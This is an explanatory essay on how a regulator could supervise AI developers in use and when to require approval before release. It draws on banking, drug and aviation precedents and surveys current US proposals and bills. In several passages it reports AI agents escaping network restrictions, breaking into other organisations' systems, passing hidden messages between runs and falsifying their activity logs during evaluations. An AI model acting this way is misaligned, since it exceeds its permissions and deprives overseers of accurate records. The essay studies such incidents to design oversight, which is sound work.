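# Designing a Regulator That Supervises AI Systems in Use

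## What it means to supervise an AI system in use

Supervision is a form of regulation in which public officials keep watching a company after it starts operating. They can demand information that outsiders never see and use their own judgement about when to act on it. Banking is the classic case. As governments start to regulate advanced AI, some researchers want them to supervise AI developers in much the same way.

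Licensing and registration are closely related to supervision. Licensing forbids an activity or a product until an authority has approved it, so a company cannot go ahead if the authority does nothing. Registration is much lighter. A company has to tell the authority who it is and what it runs, but it can operate without waiting for an answer.

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, reduces supervision to a power to gather information and discretion to act on it. The information power lets supervisors read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees at any level, without first opening an investigation into a suspected offence. Discretion lets them fit the response to what they find, from informal advice, through a required change or a delayed launch, to formal enforcement. Neither is much use alone. As the essay *Dedicated continuous supervision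 of AI companies* points out, officials who may ask for anything have to choose what to ask for, so they use discretion from the first request. They would be "well-informed spectators" without any power to act on the answers.

A bank supervisor has more discretion than a traffic officer, who can act only when a driver has broken the limit. The international standard, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024), allows a supervisor to act without a breach if, in the supervisor's judgement, a bank is likely to be engaging in unsafe or unsound practices. The supervisor can then order corrective action, impose sanctions or revoke the bank's licence.

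Wills acknowledges the risks of giving civil servants this much power. Officials may decide arbitrarily, companies may not know how to comply, and hackers may target the secrets that supervisors collect. Supervisors may also come to serve the firms they oversee instead of the public, which economists call regulatory capture. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, the longer article behind the essay, therefore argues that governments should use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can do the job, where the aim outweighs the risks of discretion, and where supervision could achieve that aim. Wills thinks frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, meet these conditions, but someone who expects lawsuits or published safety rules to be enough will disagree.

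### How older regimes watch

Officials of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, examine a bank's finances and risk management and give it a confidential rating. They also send its board written findings that describe each deficiency and what things would look like once it was fixed, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments*. Supervision is much more intensive for larger banks. In 2023, the Federal Reserve's *Approaches to Bank Supervision* reported about one examination every 12 to 18 months for a small bank and about 27 a year for each of the eight largest, plus roughly 20 that covered several banks at once.

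Medicines need monitoring after approval because the trials beforehand involve only several hundred to several thousand patients. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges on its *Postmarketing Surveillance Programs* page that these trials cannot reveal every side effect. If a drug harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a chance of 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^3,000, or about 26 per cent, of including even one case, while a million patients would produce about a hundred. The law therefore requires manufacturers to report harmful events and lets doctors and the public report them too, as the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* (2012) explains. The FDA has been processing about 6 million reports a year across all its products. Its analysts look for signals, which are patterns strong enough to justify an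 investigation but not to prove a cause. Usually the result is a new warning on the label, but on rare occasions the agency reconsiders the approval.

Makers of ordinary products, such as toasters or face cream, can generally sell them without prior approval. Market surveillance authorities then look for dangerous products already in the shops and get them taken off sale.

Software can do most of the monitoring in securities trading because every deal leaves a standard record. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) receives automated reports of all transactions in US securities markets and runs algorithms over them to look for manipulation. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the control of a government agency, in this case the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI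 companies* cautions that algorithms can only read highly standardised data and miss the unexpected things that people learn by asking. These limits also apply to supervising AI.

Aviation authorities certify each type of aircraft and then oversee its airworthiness for as long as it flies. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) offers this combination as a precedent for AI. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes how aviation authorities also depend on mandatory reports of safety occurrences, which organisations and authorities exchange.

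### The gate and the watching

Most of these regimes also require approval in advance. The founders of a national bank in the United States must get approval from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) before they establish it, according to the OCC's *Charters and Licensing Publications*. A new drug needs approval and a new airliner needs a type certificate. So the designers of an AI regulator have to decide how much to rely on licensing and how much on supervision, and they have less need to choose between the two than the debate suggests.

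Banking links licensing and ongoing supervision most closely. The Basel principles require the criteria for a licence to match those for ongoing supervision, so the licence application is something like a first examination, and supervisors can back every later one with the threat of withdrawing the licence. Regulation of medical AI in the United States concentrates more on entry to the market. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9 per cent of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

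When checks before release are weak, supervision in use also has to catch more problems than it can. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites the Boeing 737 MAX, where the regulator let the manufacturer check its own aircraft. The fault came to light only after two crashes had killed 346 people.

### Why a single check fits AI badly

A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can retrain it or replace it with another under the same name, so the model may not be the same next week. An approved pill, by contrast, has the same chemistry five years later. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls the audit before deployment "a moving target" for a similar reason. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for licensing frontier models, counts changes to a model after deployment among the dangers a regulator must be able to handle.

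Requiring new approval for every substantial update would cover changes the developer makes, but other people also change what a model can do. They connect it to a web browser, a company's files or a payment system, and wrap it in software, called scaffolding, that keeps notes and lets it work through a long task in a loop. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the resulting capability lies as much in the scaffolding as in the model. Ansari uses illustrative rather than measured figures for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which many laws use to decide whom they cover. A capability that would take 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model samples many answers or reasons for longer. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25, so the same capability could fall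 on either side of the legal line depending on how the model is run. The laws Ansari surveys attach no duties to how a model is run.

Testing before release can also miss uses that no tester foresaw and, as in drug trials, harms that are rare. If a model gives dangerous help in one conversation in a million, a test of 100,000 ordinary conversations has slightly less than a one-in-ten chance of meeting the failure even once, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about ten cases daily. Testers do better than this in practice because they look for trouble instead of sampling at random, but they can only look where they think to look. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend collecting reports of harm after release, arguing that no safety policy, however well made, prevents every serious bad outcome.

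Approval at release works least well against harm that occurs before release. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated scientific panel, report that between May and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) got round network restrictions during OpenAI's internal training and cybersecurity evaluations. The agents also passed messages between runs that should have stayed separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and another company, Hugging Face. No human directed the individual steps. Anthropic then searched roughly 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and eventually found four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Requiring approval only before a model is sold would have prevented none of these incidents. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* predicts that the most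 serious future risks will also arise before release, when developers use their best unreleased models to do AI research.

Wills's own proposal sets a condition much earlier. The law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision.

### Who can see what, and who can stop it

A bank might offer its customers a chat assistant based on another company's model. When a customer types a question, the bank's software adds instructions and perhaps some account details, then sends it all to the model developer's servers, which are often in a cloud company's data centre. The model generates an answer there, and the developer's filters may check it. The bank's software then receives the answer and either displays it or carries out the action it calls for, such as opening a payment dispute.

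The developer sees the most text. Unless a contract limits what it may keep, it can log every request and answer, along with account details and alerts from its safety filters. It also has the broadest power to intervene, since it can refuse a request, suspend an account, or alter or withdraw the model for everyone at once. But it does not know what happens after an answer is delivered, such as whether the customer followed the advice and lost money.

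A cloud company knows who rents its machines and how much they use, and it can turn the machines off, but it does not ordinarily read the data that passes through them. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies check their customers' identity and keep records for the government. These proposals suit training better than use, because training a frontier model is one very large job for one known customer, while use involves a huge number of small requests, many of them from other programs.

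The bank is the deployer, meaning that it uses someone else's model in its own service. It knows its customers and eventually hears about the consequences, and it can shut off the assistant or remove one of its tools without affecting anyone else. Supervision has already begun to reach deployers. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group of the state agencies that supervise about 79 per cent of US banks has published questions, document lists and risk tiers for their examiners. The customer sees one conversation and can complain about it. Some users are themselves the danger, and Ansari includes the user who spreads harmful requests over many accounts so that no single account looks odd.

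The evidence a regulator needs is split among different parties. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the data needed for monitoring into three kinds: how a model is integrated and used, how the applications built on it are used, and what impacts and incidents follow. Roughly, developers hold the first kind, deployers hold the second, and the third starts with the people harmed. A regulator that collected data only from developers would therefore learn little about harm, even if it learned a great deal about usage. Healthcare divides monitoring in a similar way. According to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), developers track whether a model's behaviour drifts and the organisations that adopt it track safety in use, but barriers between their data may limit both.

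Much of the technology needed to supervise AI systems in use already exists. Ansari rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use, and found that fifteen rely on technology that a major provider already runs commercially. This finding assumes a cooperative deployer and users of low to medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a hostile state that runs the model itself.

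The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The developer then receives no requests, has no accounts to suspend and cannot take the model back. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that this leaves no company in which to place a supervisor. Users can also retrain the model, which removes its built-in safeguards, although Ansari notes that controls on the surrounding platform can survive. A regulator can still make use of those controls. Large models need large machines, and people who rent those machines still go through a cloud company, as a bank's customers go through the bank. But nobody can shut the model off for all users at once, so publishing the weights is a much more consequential decision than launching a hosted model.

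### What the regulator must be able to do

The OpenAI incident gives a fair idea of the functions such a regulator needs. First, its remit has to cover internal testing, because the agents were running in internal tests and a regulator whose remit began at public release would have had no authority to ask about them. It also needs companies to report what they find. Engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May, and a reporting duty has to specify whether companies must report something like that before anyone knows what it means. Finally, the regulator needs its own data, because the agents had falsified their activity logs, and a company can pass on false records without knowing they are false.

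Detection means recognizing that scattered oddities are connected, which in this case took about two months. An audit in July revealed what the May traffic had meant, and a regulator needs the same ability to examine records, systems and staff itself instead of waiting for the company to do it. The last function is intervention. Bank supervisors escalate in steps that both sides know in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. Someone also has to check that the order worked. When OpenAI rebuilt the service that its agents had been using and wiped their message board, the agents made a new board within days of the evaluations restarting.

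## What to approve before release and what to watch afterwards

Most people who want to license frontier AI also want officials to monitor it after release, so the regulator's designer has to decide what needs approval in advance and leave the rest to supervision. The choice depends on how much harm a bad model would do before anyone stopped it, and on whether a test could catch the problem before release.

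### Proposals for licensing

Licensing became a popular idea in 2023. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, told a congressional hearing that AI needed an "FDA-like regulatory regime" to weigh the risks and benefits of large-scale deployment. Markus Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They wanted safety standards, registration and reporting duties, and a way to enforce the standards, such as licensing or giving powers to a supervisor.

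The best argument for an FDA-like body is that it changes companies' incentives. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as mandatory testing whose results the regulator uses to decide whether a company may go ahead. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would, so the company tests more. Drug companies also make more money from their newest products than from older ones, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with the agency that must approve their next product. Frontier developers release new models far more often than drug companies release new drugs, so this incentive could be even stronger for them.

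Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, proposed that licensing start before a model exists. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model there and another to offer it to customers. Smith wanted the early licences because a foreign government could steal a model during training, before its release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also proposed licensing in 2023, but their later bill would require less. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which they introduced in September 2025, would make developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations take part in an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day. Developers would not have to pass the tests,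 which makes sense if the government does not yet know what a pass should look like. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress.

By June 2026 Anthropic, the leading developer that makes Claude, was asking for more than this. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares frontier models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails its safety tests. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 the company supported only transparency rules, because nobody knew what form the risks would take and a detailed law might have missed the important ones. He thinks that stage ended when Claude Mythos Preview showed how much damage a model could do in cybersecurity.

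The accompanying framework is more tentative than the essay. Anthropic (2026) would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would test their models for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. An outside evaluator would check their work. A government agency could then act if the developer had not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in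 use.

This is weaker than a licence, because the developer can release a model without waiting for an answer. Anthropic also offers legislators optional limits on the agency, such as requiring it to go to court or forbidding it to act on its own assessment of risk. These limits make it harder for officials to delay an application to punish a company they dislike. But a dangerous model will go on sale unless somebody notices and acts in time. Under OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, the evaluator cannot block a deployment at all, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

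In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, extended the plan to unreleased models. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and the government could block either step as well as a commercial release. Stanton also reports that outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. The plan would also limit the pace of progress across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes this limit as capability thresholds that a model may cross only if its safety and security have improved to match.

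The most unusual part of the plan is a waiting period. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. A model much stronger than its predecessors would therefore have to wait before it could help to build the next one, which would give people time to study it. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that he recommends 60 to 90 days and that Anthropic has adopted 14 days for itself. A waiting period has a practical advantage over a licence because nobody has to invent a reliable test first.

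Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes these proposals as poorly received outside Anthropic. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis from the Washington research institute CSIS, found that the most demanding AI bills in US states failed, while modest ones that followed existing industry practice became law.

### A voluntary review that worked like a licence

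The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary review of AI models before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to qualify for review, using classified tests of their hacking abilities. Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. That limited release may come well before the public launch. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing, although some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

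The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that licensing came about anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to end public access to two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, explaining that the government had requested the limit. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and promised to work with the government towards a general release. On 8 July the news outlet Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI its approval.

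OpenAI waited for permission, as a company does when it needs a licence, although no rule required it to. One launch by one company is weak evidence of a system, and OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay without any threat. But Altman's reaction suggests it would not have, and OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that distrusts this administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate but objects to the secrecy and the lack of a law. The administration finished its framework in August without publishing it, so outsiders don't know what standard a model must meet or whether rival companies face the same one. The think tank wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. This should also appeal to some opponents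 of licensing, because a government that believes a model is dangerous and has no legal power to stop it will probably improvise a way to do so. Companies would then face the same delay as under licensing, but without published criteria or a right of appeal.

### What approval needs in order to work

Approval works for medicines because many other conditions are met. The first one Carpenter and Ezell give is that the regulator approves a molecule, which stays the same from one patient to the next, so results from thousands of patients can be combined. The regulator also knows which companies are developing drugs and can see that they are running trials. Researchers have studied some of the main dangers, such as liver damage, for decades and can measure them well. Doctors and insurers also make it hard to sell an unapproved drug to many patients.

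Frontier AI meets some of these conditions. It has few developers, most of them well known, and training takes so much computing power that the cloud companies supplying it could notice an undeclared project. But Carpenter and Ezell see two large obstacles: rules on testing and development would be hard to enforce, and there are no established indicators of catastrophic risk. They conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet, but expect that regulators could create some of them by experimenting with lighter rules.

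The poor quality of the tests is probably the most serious objection to licensing. Smith, who favours licences, wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was in its infancy and that developers kept finding new capabilities after release. Anthropic still described the discipline as young in 2026. Carpenter and Ezell compare AI testers' blind spots with those of the stress tests that US regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, none of which included a large enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better during a test than in use. A weak test might do harm if a pass makes customers and officials less careful.

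Supporters can reply that an approval rule creates a demand for better tests. The FDA began without good tests, and its standards developed together with the science of clinical trials. But the agency's history can also support the other side. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 let the federal government inspect medicines already on the market and remove them. Review before sale came only in the 1930s, after regulatory crises, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory in 1962. A country could regulate AI in the same order, watching first and adding approval once it knew what to test. This approach relies on the country surviving any crisis it learns from, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the most severe harms may be hard to recover from.

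Models that change after approval are easier to handle. Anthropic's framework requires new documents only when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable in one of the four risk areas than anything it has released before, or a comparable model with materially weaker safeguards. An approval rule could use the same trigger. It would exempt routine updates but cover, for example, a developer that switched off a filter to please its customers. It would not cover changes that customers make themselves, so supervision has to deal with those.

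Companies' strongest objection to approval before release is the delay. Amodei, who wants new controls on AI but a faster process for medicines, says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. Most of that time goes on trials, and Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of drug approval to the experiments and relatively little to the agency's decision. A review of frontier models need not take nearly as long, since a test on a computer can run in hours or days. But even a few weeks matter in this industry. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model from November to January and that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial". The leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, and Parekh puts their usual lead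 over China at six to twelve months at most. A rule that delays every American company equally does not change their order, but it does reduce their lead over China.

As a compromise, a regulator could approve products quickly and require further studies afterwards, but the FDA's experience with this is discouraging. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of new drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to further research. A company has much less reason to hurry once its product is on sale. A regulator could address this by making a company's next approval depend on whether it had kept the promises attached to its last one, and a frontier developer would soon need another approval. The ban on further releases in Anthropic's framework would have much the same effect.

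Licensing can also protect large companies, since they can afford lawyers and test teams that a newcomer cannot. Smith, among others, warned that excessive rules could lock in the dominance of a few firms. Thresholds based on revenue or spending would partly address this concern. A start-up that spends $50 million a year, for example, would be exempt from Anthropic's proposed rules. But Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval works best in an industry with few firms, because officials can then keep track of them all. If they are right, the concentration that critics fear also makes licensing practical. If training becomes cheaper, dangerous models will come from companies below the threshold, and the regulator will have to choose between covering many small firms and missing some of the risk. Anthropic suggests replacing the computing threshold with one based on capability, which would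 cover the right models, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law applies to it.

### Rules before harm and payment after it

Some opponents of licensing would rely mainly on the courts, where people harmed by an AI system could sue. The classic analysis of this choice is *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 paper by the economist Steven Shavell. Shavell asked when society should set safety rules in advance and when it should let companies decide for themselves and pay for any harm they cause. The answer depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm it might do, how likely it is to escape a lawsuit, and how much regulation and liability each cost to administer.

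Liability tends to make better use of developers' knowledge and cost less to run than regulation before release. A developer knows its model far better than any official, so an official who writes detailed rules may demand useless precautions and overlook useful ones. An approval system must also examine every model, including the harmless ones, while courts deal only with cases where something went wrong.

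The other considerations favour rules in advance, at least for the largest harms. If a company has assets of $50 billion and its model causes $500 billion of damage, the company can lose only a tenth of that amount, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to be careful. Victims may also be unable to sue. If a criminal empties someone's bank account, the victim may never learn that an AI model wrote the fraudulent message, let alone which model.

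Shavell concluded that society should often use both safety regulation and liability, as most countries do for cars and medicines. Anthropic's framework would also keep both, because a developer that complied with the federal rules could still be sued under state law. Supervision in use falls between the two, since officials can act after release but before anyone is harmed. Their access to the company also means they know more about its systems, which reduces one of the problems with detailed rules. Supervision does much less to solve the problem of a company that cannot pay for the harm it causes, because the supervisor has to find the danger before it leads to a very large loss.

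### A rule for choosing

Requiring approval before release makes sense if a bad model would do a lot of harm before officials could stop it, or harm that nobody could undo, and if testing would catch a good share of such models. If the damage would build up slowly, show up quickly in reports and stop when the developer switched the model off, supervising it in use will usually be cheaper.

This can be put as a comparison. Let *p* be the chance that a new model is dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous models that the tests catch, *H* the harm that a dangerous model does if it is released, and *D* the cost of delaying one release. Adding an approval requirement to supervision is worthwhile if

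*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

The left side is the expected harm that approval prevents per model, and the right side is the burden that approval imposes. If a dangerous model does a steady amount of harm, *h*, each day and officials take *T* days to find and stop it, then the total harm, *H*, is *h* × *T* plus any damage that continues after the shutdown. *h* measures how fast harm builds up, *T* depends mostly on how easy the harm is to detect, and the last term covers harm that can't be reversed.

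Some invented numbers show how much the answer can vary. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models a year, and one of them is dangerous. Approval delays each model by 30 days, and each day costs the public $2 million in lost benefits. That comes to $60 million a model, or $1.2 billion a year. Suppose also that the tests catch a dangerous model 60 per cent of the time, and that a dangerous model does $10 million of harm a day once released.

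If supervisors find and stop a harmful model in ten days, it does $100 million of harm. Approval before release would prevent an average of $60 million of that harm but cost $1.2 billion. If the harm is hard to notice and supervisors take 300 days, the same model does $3 billion of harm, and approval would prevent an average of $1.8 billion. With these figures, approval is worth its cost only when supervisors would take longer than 200 days to find and stop the model.

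Irreversible harm changes the ranking even when detection is quick. Suppose the dangerous model causes a single loss of $4 billion on its first day, for instance by helping someone start an epidemic. Shutting the model down on day ten would prevent none of that loss. Approval would prevent $2.4 billion of it on average. But if the tests caught only one dangerous model in five, approval would prevent $800 million on average, and the delay would again cost more than it saved. The table adds the cost of delay to the harm that remains.

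| Invented case | Supervision only | Approval and supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Officials stop the model in 10 days | $0.1 billion | $1.24 billion |
| Officials stop the model in 300 days | $3 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Irreversible loss on the first day | $4 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Irreversible loss, and tests catch one in five | $4 billion | $4.4 billion |

The example leaves out false alarms. If the tests also led the regulator to delay a tenth of the 19 harmless models by another 90 days, approval would cost about $340 million more a year. The ranking would stay the same in all four cases, but a more cautious regulator could easily change it.

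The bottom row shows that a licence based on poor tests isn't worth requiring, but that doesn't make the model any safer to release. A regulator with only poor tests can reduce the harm in other ways. It can ask for the model to be released only to a small group at first, as the US government did with GPT-5.6. This postpones many of the benefits but provides evidence from real use. The regulator can also base its approval on something easier to check than the model's character, such as whether the developer has secured the weights against theft.

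Nobody knows the true values of *p* and *H* for frontier models. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can assign reliable probabilities to these risks, and they warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can imagine the end of the world. With a large enough *H*, the formula would justify almost any delay. The formula is more useful for identifying what people disagree about. Someone who opposes approval for a particular kind of model should be able to say whether they expect problems to be detected quickly, harm to be limited, or tests to be useless. Evidence can inform each of these expectations.

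### Applying the rule to four kinds of release

**A hosted chatbot** is the easiest system to leave to supervision after release. The developer can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, and users will soon complain if it starts giving bad tax advice. The main exception is dangerous knowledge, since someone who has learned from a chatbot how to make a pathogen still knows it after the chatbot is shut down. Approval should therefore concentrate on a short list of severe risks, like the four in Anthropic's framework. Testers have a fair chance of detecting these because they know which questions to ask, and they should test both the model and the filters around it. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted something like this. Parekh reports that it has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve.

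An agent with access to computers can do harm without waiting for a person to act on its advice. It can delete files or send money within seconds, and it can break into another company's network, as agents from OpenAI and Anthropic did during tests in 2026. A bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but nobody can undo the theft of secret data. Tests of the model alone are a poor guide to these risks because what an agent can do depends on the tools and passwords its deployer gives it.

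It would be sensible to approve an agent's permissions separately from the model it runs on. An agent that reads documents and writes drafts could operate under supervision, without prior approval. One that controls a power company's systems would need approval for that use, and the deployer would have to show that it could stop the agent and restore what the agent had changed. California similarly issues separate permits for testing automated vehicles and for deploying them. Logs of everything the agent does would help people detect problems sooner, as long as the agent cannot alter them.

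**An open-weight release** is irreversible, because the developer cannot recall the copies that others have downloaded. It does not know where those copies are, and deleting the original does not affect them. It also cannot force an update on them, so someone who wants to misuse the old version can keep it even if the developer publishes a safer one. In the formula, the time to shutdown is therefore infinite, and supervisors can do little more than limit the damage.

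If an open-weight model needs approval, it needs it before publication. It also needs harder tests than a hosted model. Testers should try to remove its safeguards by retraining it, because some users will do so. Testers should also allow for better tools that people may attach to the model in later years. It would help if the developer first offered the model as a hosted service for a few months, so that supervisors can learn from real use while the developer can still withdraw the model, although researchers who need the weights would have to wait.

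There are good reasons to use this power sparingly. If an equally capable model is already available for download, blocking another one prevents very little harm, so the regulator should look at what the new model adds. A national regulator also cannot stop a foreign developer from publishing weights that people in the regulator's country can download. For this reason, Carpenter and Ezell think international agreement matters far more for AI than for medicines. And where the tests are too poor to separate safe models from dangerous ones, the only reliable way to prevent an irreversible release of a dangerous model is to block every release, and people would then lose everything they could have done with the harmless ones.

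**A model used only inside the company** is never released, so approval at release would not cover it. Customers cannot complain about it, and outsiders may not know that it exists, so harm could go unnoticed for a long time. If an agent escaped its controls or a spy stole the weights, the damage could be irreversible. Under the rule, this is a strong case for approval in advance, but the approval must be required at an earlier event, such as the start of a large training run or the first internal use. Amodei proposes both in his November plan.

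Tests are again the weak point, because a company cannot test a model that it has not trained yet. Approval at the start of training can therefore cover only things like security, the developer's plans and the behaviour of earlier models. Once the model exists, its developer will want to use it immediately, and some of the most valuable uses will be in AI research. At this stage, a waiting period may work better than a licence. Under Anthropic's 14-day version, staff can still use the new model for safety and security work, and only research aimed at making future models more capable has to wait. Whether 14 days or 90 is right depends on how long it takes to find a serious fault in a new model. A wait of any length is wasted unless someone outside the development team is looking for faults, which Amodei's embedded evaluators could do.

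## Whom to supervise, and which body should do it

A law that creates a supervisor has to define which companies it covers, usually before anyone knows which models will turn out to be dangerous. Legislators therefore choose something measurable that they hope correlates with danger, such as the computing power used to develop a model, the developer's revenue or spending, what the model can do, or what people use it for.

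### Ways to draw the boundary

Training compute has been the usual test for deciding which developers to supervise. A developer can estimate it before a training run starts, so the law can apply before the model exists. A compute threshold also exempts almost all developers. According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), only a handful of models on the market had passed 10^26 operations by July 2026.

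But training compute is a poor guide to the capabilities of models that reason at length before they answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Training compute is also hard to count. Developers restart failed runs, generate training data with other models, and may one day update a model continuously while customers use it. Legislators would have to decide which of these count, and companies near the threshold would favor rules that kept them below it.

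The capability threshold that Anthropic suggests would require testing every model first. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it would also give developers a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one would bring them under regulation.

Rules that depend on how people use AI can cover far more companies than anyone intended. HB 1709, a Texas bill from 2025, would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affected people's access to jobs and services such as loans. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an employer might have needed an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advert. The employer also couldn't do much about a model that had learned during training to deceive people.

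They would rather regulate companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. Such companies are few and change more slowly than their models, so generalist officials can keep track of them. Many of the risks also involve the company as a whole. An employee could sabotage its safety systems, or a foreign government could steal an algorithm and use it to build a powerful model of its own. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a very capable agent and a weaker model that knows unpublished details about making a pathogen.

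A regulator that supervises companies also doesn't have to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Each developer could report at fixed intervals any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems, whatever it called those systems.

This is a better argument for supervising the whole company, once the law covers it, than for using spending to decide which companies to cover. A spending test raises accounting problems, such as how much of a data centre counts as research if it also serves customers. It also misses dangerous models that have become cheap to make. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this, and say they "do not have any very good answer" on how to regulate risky systems behind the frontier.

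### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, combines several of these tests. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It has three tiers, and each adds duties to those of the tier before it.

The lowest tier contains every company that has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These companies must publish a report on each new frontier model they release and tell the government about critical safety incidents. A company enters the middle tier if, over the previous 36 months, it has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It must then publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for a yearly audit of whether it did. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue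 and $10 billion in spending over the same period. Companies at that level must also hire a licensed outside assessor to judge whether the plan and the safeguards are good enough.

Only companies in the upper two tiers have to register. They need no approval, but they may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model until they have filed a statement and paid a fee. The statement gives the company's names, offices, main owners and three contacts, but not its models. The specific penalty for failing to file is $10,000 a day, which over a year comes to about 1 per cent of what a company at the bottom of the middle tier spends on AI. Developers in the lowest tier don't have to register, so the regulator might not hear of one until it released a model or had an accident.

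Another weakness is that the FRONTIER Act allows the official in charge only to raise the thresholds, even though the official must set them to cover the developers who pose catastrophic risks, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the official could not lower the threshold to 10^25 in response.

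State laws in California, New York and Illinois use a simpler financial test, and reserve their heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The federal bill would override much of these laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsor's own summary lists all three. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June limited the override to three years. The July bill has no time limit and is much narrower than the June draft. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes how the draft extended to AI literacy and workforce development.

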